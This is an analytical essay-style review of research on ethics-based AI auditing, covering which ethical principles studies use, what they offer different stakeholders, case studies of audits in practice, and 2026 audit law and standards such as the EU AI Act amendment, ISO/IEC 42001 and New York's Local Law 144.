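Two of the review's authors, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, also wrote a study in the sample (P53) with Niukkanen. *What about investors?* (2022) considers environmental, social and governance (ESG) analyses as tools for ethics-based AI auditing. It is weaker evidence than *AI4People*, since an ESG analysis can treat AI as a social or governance risk without considering its energy use. Still, "environment" was one of the review's search terms for sustainability. It would be safer to conclude that the studies rarely, if ever, use the three principles as standards for an audit.

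The review suggests that job losses, autonomous warfare and the role of people in automated work are missing because the literature concentrates on individuals and particular social groups. It also argues that the field tends to reduce ethics to bias, which researchers can measure and try to correct with technical methods. The missing topics are harder to handle in this way.

As evidence, Laine and colleagues point to the number of studies that discuss bias within the fairness category, but they don't give it. Their section on non-maleficence is better evidence, because it cites eleven sources that discuss harm in connection with fairness and bias and only three that discuss it in connection with security. So even when the studies discuss preventing harm, the harm is often a biased decision.

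Sustainability has since received more attention outside the auditing literature. *The ethics in sustainable AI* (Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ethical side of academic work on AI's environmental sustainability.

### The 2025 review of generative AI

The Turku authors returned to the list of principles in a scoping review of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. For this review, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2025), in *Understanding the Ethics of Generative AI*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work on ethics and either generative AI or large language models. They selected 27 articles in English, published before April 2024, that contained a list of ethical principles or issues. They sorted these lists into the Jobin framework and made new categories for what did not fit:

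- Respect for intellectual property: recognising creators' rights over their work, with attribution and compensation.
- Truthfulness: representing facts accurately, including when nobody intends to deceive.
- Robustness: performing consistently and coping with unexpected inputs.
- Recognition of malicious uses: anticipating and preventing manipulation, impersonation and similar abuse.
- Sociocultural responsibility: considering effects on work, democracy, culture and power.
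- Human-centric design: putting users' needs and well-being first, and avoiding harms such as excessive dependence on the system.

Laine and colleagues call an issue "new" if it is more prominent with generative AI than with earlier systems. Some of the new categories still overlap with old ones. They put "intentional misuse" under non-maleficence but "malicious use" under a new principle, and overreliance appears under both trust and human-centric design. The AI HLEG guidelines had already included robustness and protection against malicious use. Intellectual property and truthfulness are the clearest additions, and Laine and colleagues emphasise both, along with human-centric design.

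The 2025 review partly fills the gap left by the three missing principles. Five of the 27 articles raise environmental issues such as energy use and pollution, and sustainability receives more attention than any of the other less common principles in the Jobin framework. The evidence on dignity and solidarity comes from a single article, Stahl and Eke's 2024 study of ChatGPT. Sociocultural responsibility also covers the labour market, one of the topics that the earlier review had found missing.

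These gaps are in the list of principles, not in auditing practice. The search did not require any mention of auditing, and Laine and colleagues present the results as a foundation for future audit methods, so we can't tell from the 2025 review whether auditors have begun to test for sustainability or truthfulness.

The review suggests that organisations handle conflicts between principles, such as the one between privacy and fairness testing, by ranking their principles, examining each conflicting pair closely, and continuously monitoring the most fundamental ones. It does not rank the 17 principles or work through a conflict in detail. It also assumes that the most critical ethical issues will have emerged in the first years of mainstream use, which is hard to reconcile with its remark that many issues may not yet have come to light.

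## What the studies offer developers, auditors, regulators and the public

Laine and colleagues' second question is what the studies offer different people, and they identify six groups of stakeholders and three kinds of knowledge contribution. Cognitive contributions are guidance that helps people make sense of an issue or a regulation. Pragmatic contributions are methods, tools and frameworks for carrying out all or part of an audit. Normative contributions are awareness and empowerment, which help people understand AI systems and have some control over them.

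| Group | Studies | Guidance | Methods, tools and frameworks | Awareness and empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System developers and deployers | 31 | Yes | Yes | |
| Wider public | 30 | | | Yes |
| Researchers | 25 | Yes | Yes | |
| Auditors | 23 | | Yes | |
| AI system users | 17 | | Yes | Yes |
| Regulators | 16 | Yes | | |

The counts add up to 142 because a study can belong to several groups.

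### What each group receives

The studies mostly offer developers and deployers tools and procedures, along with advice on avoiding harm and liability. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Deborah Raji and co-authors, presents the SMACTR framework (P1), named after the stages of an internal audit: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A team inside the company decides what to audit and against which principles, identifies who is involved with the system, collects the documents, tests the system, and compares the results with what the company promised.

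AI Fairness 360 (P48) is an open-source Python toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in a model. Developers can use it to improve their algorithms, and researchers can use it to compare theirs. The review also lists it as a tool for users, which seems optimistic, because a rejected loan applicant, for example, is unlikely to have the model, the data or the programming skills it requires.

The public benefits mainly from other people's work. One study (P52) audited an algorithm that makes predictions about employment. It found that the documentation did not match how the algorithm worked in practice and that the model contained subjective variables. Fixing these problems would benefit jobseekers, including those who had never heard of the audit.

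The studies give researchers methods, concepts and groundwork for further research. For example, Sandvig and co-authors (P31) outline five audit designs for investigating algorithms. One study for auditors (P68) provides a method for testing whether an algorithm discriminates when it delivers job advertisements. The method does not require access to the algorithm.

For users, the best example is Hong Shen and co-authors' everyday algorithm auditing (P60), in which people detect and question a system's harmful behaviour during normal use. Someone might notice that an image search for an occupation shows almost only men, and compare results with other users.

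For regulators, the studies analyse existing law and propose new forms of oversight. Cobbe and co-authors (P88) draw on how human decisions are reviewed under administrative law. They break an automated decision into its technical and organisational parts, so a regulator can determine what records each part should produce. Mökander and Axente (P71) suggest that regulators provide standard reporting formats, help organisations exchange knowledge, advise on conflicts between values, and set up an independent body to oversee ethics-based audits.

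### How reliable the groupings are

Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki searched each study for explicit mentions of a target group. If they found none, they inferred the group from the content. They don't report how often they did this, so readers can't tell which target groups were explicitly mentioned and which the reviewers inferred.

Some of the review's assignments are odd. It lists SMACTR only under developers, although SMACTR is a framework for internal auditing. It lists P6 only under the public, although P6 describes the audit design and disclosure procedure behind *Gender Shades*, which an auditor could copy.

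Seven entries (P5, P19, P32, P46, P53, P63 and P82) have no group. They include the study of the American health-risk algorithm and the paper from which the review takes its definition of ethics-based auditing. That paper (P63) appears under regulators in the review's summary of contributions, so its absence from the counts is probably an oversight. P82 is the second entry for everyday algorithm auditing; the first is counted under developers, the public and users.

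The count of 30 studies for the wider public is the hardest to interpret. Laine and colleagues write that audits mostly benefit people indirectly, and that studies aimed at developers or auditors are often ultimately meant to ensure the public is treated fairly. By that standard, nearly all the studies of bias could count. Of the 30 studies counted, 23 are also counted for another group. The other seven include a technical overview of bias in word embeddings (P17), the numerical representations of words that language software uses. The public may benefit from that work but is unlikely to read it. The review should have separated studies addressed to the public from studies meant to benefit it.

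The three kinds of contribution are easier to defend, but the review's claim that tools predominate is too strong. Its summary table lists the studies behind each contribution. Sorting the rows by kind gives 35 studies that offer guidance, 28 that offer methods or tools, and 23 that offer awareness or empowerment, with some studies counted more than once. Two rows don't clearly fit any kind, and counting both as tools would raise that total to 38, only just ahead of guidance. Tools do reach the most groups, four of the six, which may explain the claim.

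### Two studies of audits in practice

Laine and colleagues identify several gaps in the literature. Two studies of practice help show whether these gaps matter to auditors.

The first is about AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with about 76,000 employees. Its board published five ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020, and the company underwent an audit against them in the last quarter of 2021. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the company for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

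The auditor, an outside professional services firm, assessed the company's overall AI governance and examined selected projects in depth. It relied on interviews and documents and did not test any models. The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours. About four full-time staff had also been coordinating AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

Mökander and Floridi's study is a detailed account of a single company, and AstraZeneca funds Mökander's doctoral research. They describe the difficulties of carrying out an audit but did not measure whether the audit changed the behaviour of any AI system.

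For the second, broader study, *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people from 23 organisations in seven countries who conduct or coordinate such audits. The interviews took place between April and August 2022. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five had staff who audited their own. All the interviewees worked in the private sector, so the results may not apply to audits by journalists, public bodies or campaign groups. They were also describing their own work and may have made it sound more useful than it was.

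Schiff and colleagues found that the audits followed the planning, performing and reporting stages of a financial audit. Auditors mainly identified risks and validated models, and they concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability. Many auditors had no specific measure of success, and some said they had never thought about it. Almost all the reports were for readers inside the audited company.

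### Tools and the work of auditing

According to the review, the literature concentrates on technical tools for narrow issues and neglects the process of auditing. The evidence from practice supports the criticism about process. Few of the 93 studies deal with how an organisation runs an audit, yet the auditors and companies had most of their trouble with this.

At AstraZeneca, the first problem was deciding what to audit. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager said their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis using long-established statistical techniques. The company settled on a list of examples instead of a definition. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a standard statistical test used in data analysis.

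This was practical, but it did not produce an inventory of the company's AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to identify and select projects for closer review, and a company less cooperative than AstraZeneca could have hidden its worst systems. For systems bought from other firms, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see what data the suppliers had used.

The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed often found that clients had no list of their models, no record of why they had made design choices, and no demographic data for fairness tests. A bias-detection toolkit solves none of these problems. Some auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to create basic documentation, and one said that no organisation was ready to put its algorithms through an audit.

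Auditors also complained that there were no clear standard tests or metrics even for bias, the subject that the literature covers most. Many definitions of fairness already exist, so auditors probably need agreement on which to use more than they need another one.

The AstraZeneca case also shows the limits of an audit without technical tests. One employee asked what questions about assumptions and documentation had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi concede that such an audit can't verify the effects self-learning systems may have over time, but they defend the approach because it requires less access to confidential code and can improve systems the company hasn't built yet.

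### Managers and investors

Laine and colleagues were surprised that no study targeted organisational managers, since managers should want to know whether their AI systems meet requirements. The gap comes partly from the review's categories, because a manager at a company that uses AI could belong under "deployers". Several studies also contain advice that only managers could carry out. P38 makes recommendations for teams, organisations and whole industries, and P84 examines how a company's culture and structure affect its work on responsible AI. Mökander and Axente set out to show where audits should connect with an organisation's existing governance, but the review lists their paper under the public, auditors and regulators.

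Even so, managers get much less attention in the literature than in practice. AstraZeneca's audit was for internal decision-makers, and much of the evidence came from interviews with them. Messages about AI governance worked best when senior executives supported them. Auditors in the interview study often dealt with executives and product managers, and said individual leaders were important in getting a company to commission an audit. The 93 studies offer managers little help with budgets, responsibilities or choosing an auditor.

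The evidence that investors want AI audits is weaker. The review calls them a neglected group that may be highly interested in audit results, and cites *What about investors?* (P53) in support. But in that study, Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki concluded that responsibility for AI was not yet a standard part of ESG investment analysis, which suggests that demand was limited. The review's counts don't assign the study to any group, so they slightly understate how much the sample covers investors.

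In the interviews, most auditors also named regulation as a reason for companies to seek an audit, and reputation came second. There was less agreement that investors or boards played a major role, and auditors rarely engaged with shareholders. *Outsider Oversight* disputes Kai-Fu Lee's idea that ESG reporting is a good model for AI audits, arguing that the experience with ESG in many ways counts against it. Investors may become an important audience, but they would first need access to the audit reports.

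### Who already understands the ethics

The review also argues that the literature assumes developers, researchers and regulators are already ethically aware. The studies offer these groups guidance or tools, and offer awareness and empowerment only to users and the public.

For developers and their colleagues, the AstraZeneca case supports this criticism. One employee reported having to remind data-protection specialists that AI ethics covers more than privacy. Research and development staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks. Writing the principles took over six months and embedding them took another year, and parts of the company still didn't know about the document explaining them at the time of the audit.

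The audit itself raised awareness of the principles, because managers who knew auditors were coming discussed them with their teams. The most productive moments came when auditors and in-house experts debated how to measure properties such as fairness. Mökander and Axente had already argued that an auditor's main responsibility should be to prompt this kind of deliberation. Prompting it is a normative contribution to developers, which the review's scheme does not record.

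Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, doubts that interviews and documents can reveal enough about what developers do. Between October and December 2023, Wu observed an AI lab at a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organisation while it built a system to produce reports on international conferences. Wu argues that developers' values enter a system through everyday choices, and that official records usually leave out the alternatives they rejected. Wu proposes an "ethnographic audit trail", a record of those choices that an observer keeps during development.

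This would give auditors evidence they now lack. It would also put an observer inside the company for months. Wu's single case can't show whether a commercial developer would accept that, or whether people would behave normally while watched. Neither Wu's study nor the two studies of audits tests the ethical awareness of regulators or academic researchers, so that part of the review's criticism remains a reasonable guess.

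The wider public is the second-largest group in the literature, but the review's figures don't show that, in practice, auditors seldom consulted members of the public or vulnerable groups and companies seldom published the results. People can't challenge findings they don't know about, though fairer systems could still benefit them.

### Audit law and standards in late 2026

Legislation could change this by requiring audits or publication. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, after the reviewed studies were published, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

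*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed those duties. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the Council of the EU gives the date as 2 August 2028. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay gives policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidelines, which the auditors interviewed in 2022 had complained were lacking.

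The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to show that it meets the legal requirements before putting it on the market. This is called a conformity assessment. For most stand-alone systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an independent body, and AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure for that product.

Providers must also keep checking their systems after sale. The law firm Steptoe notes that they still need a monitoring system and plan, but that the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the plan. The Commission must instead issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. This guidance is a weaker version of the standard reporting formats that Mökander and Axente recommended.

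The amendment may also make bias audits easier. It further allows organisations to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. This addresses part of the conflict between privacy and fairness testing.

Self-assessment is common in this area. *Outsider Oversight* observes that audit laws and proposals tend to favour internal audits, which the audited companies commission, pay for and control. These audits can find faults early, as SMACTR is meant to do, but they give outsiders little reason to trust the results.

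International standards, which the review left out, provide another route. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and controls an organisation uses to manage its AI. The standard requires regular internal audits, and an outside body can also certify that an organisation meets it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these certifying bodies, including the competence of their auditors. Certification assesses the organisation, as AstraZeneca's audit did, and doesn't show that a particular model treats people fairly.

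New York City's Local Law 144 takes almost the opposite approach. Employers can use an automated tool to help make hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, which gives ratios like the 0.66 in the shortlisting example. The law sets no minimum ratio.

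In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about the tools. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so missing documents don't prove that an employer broke it. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or has ignored the law.
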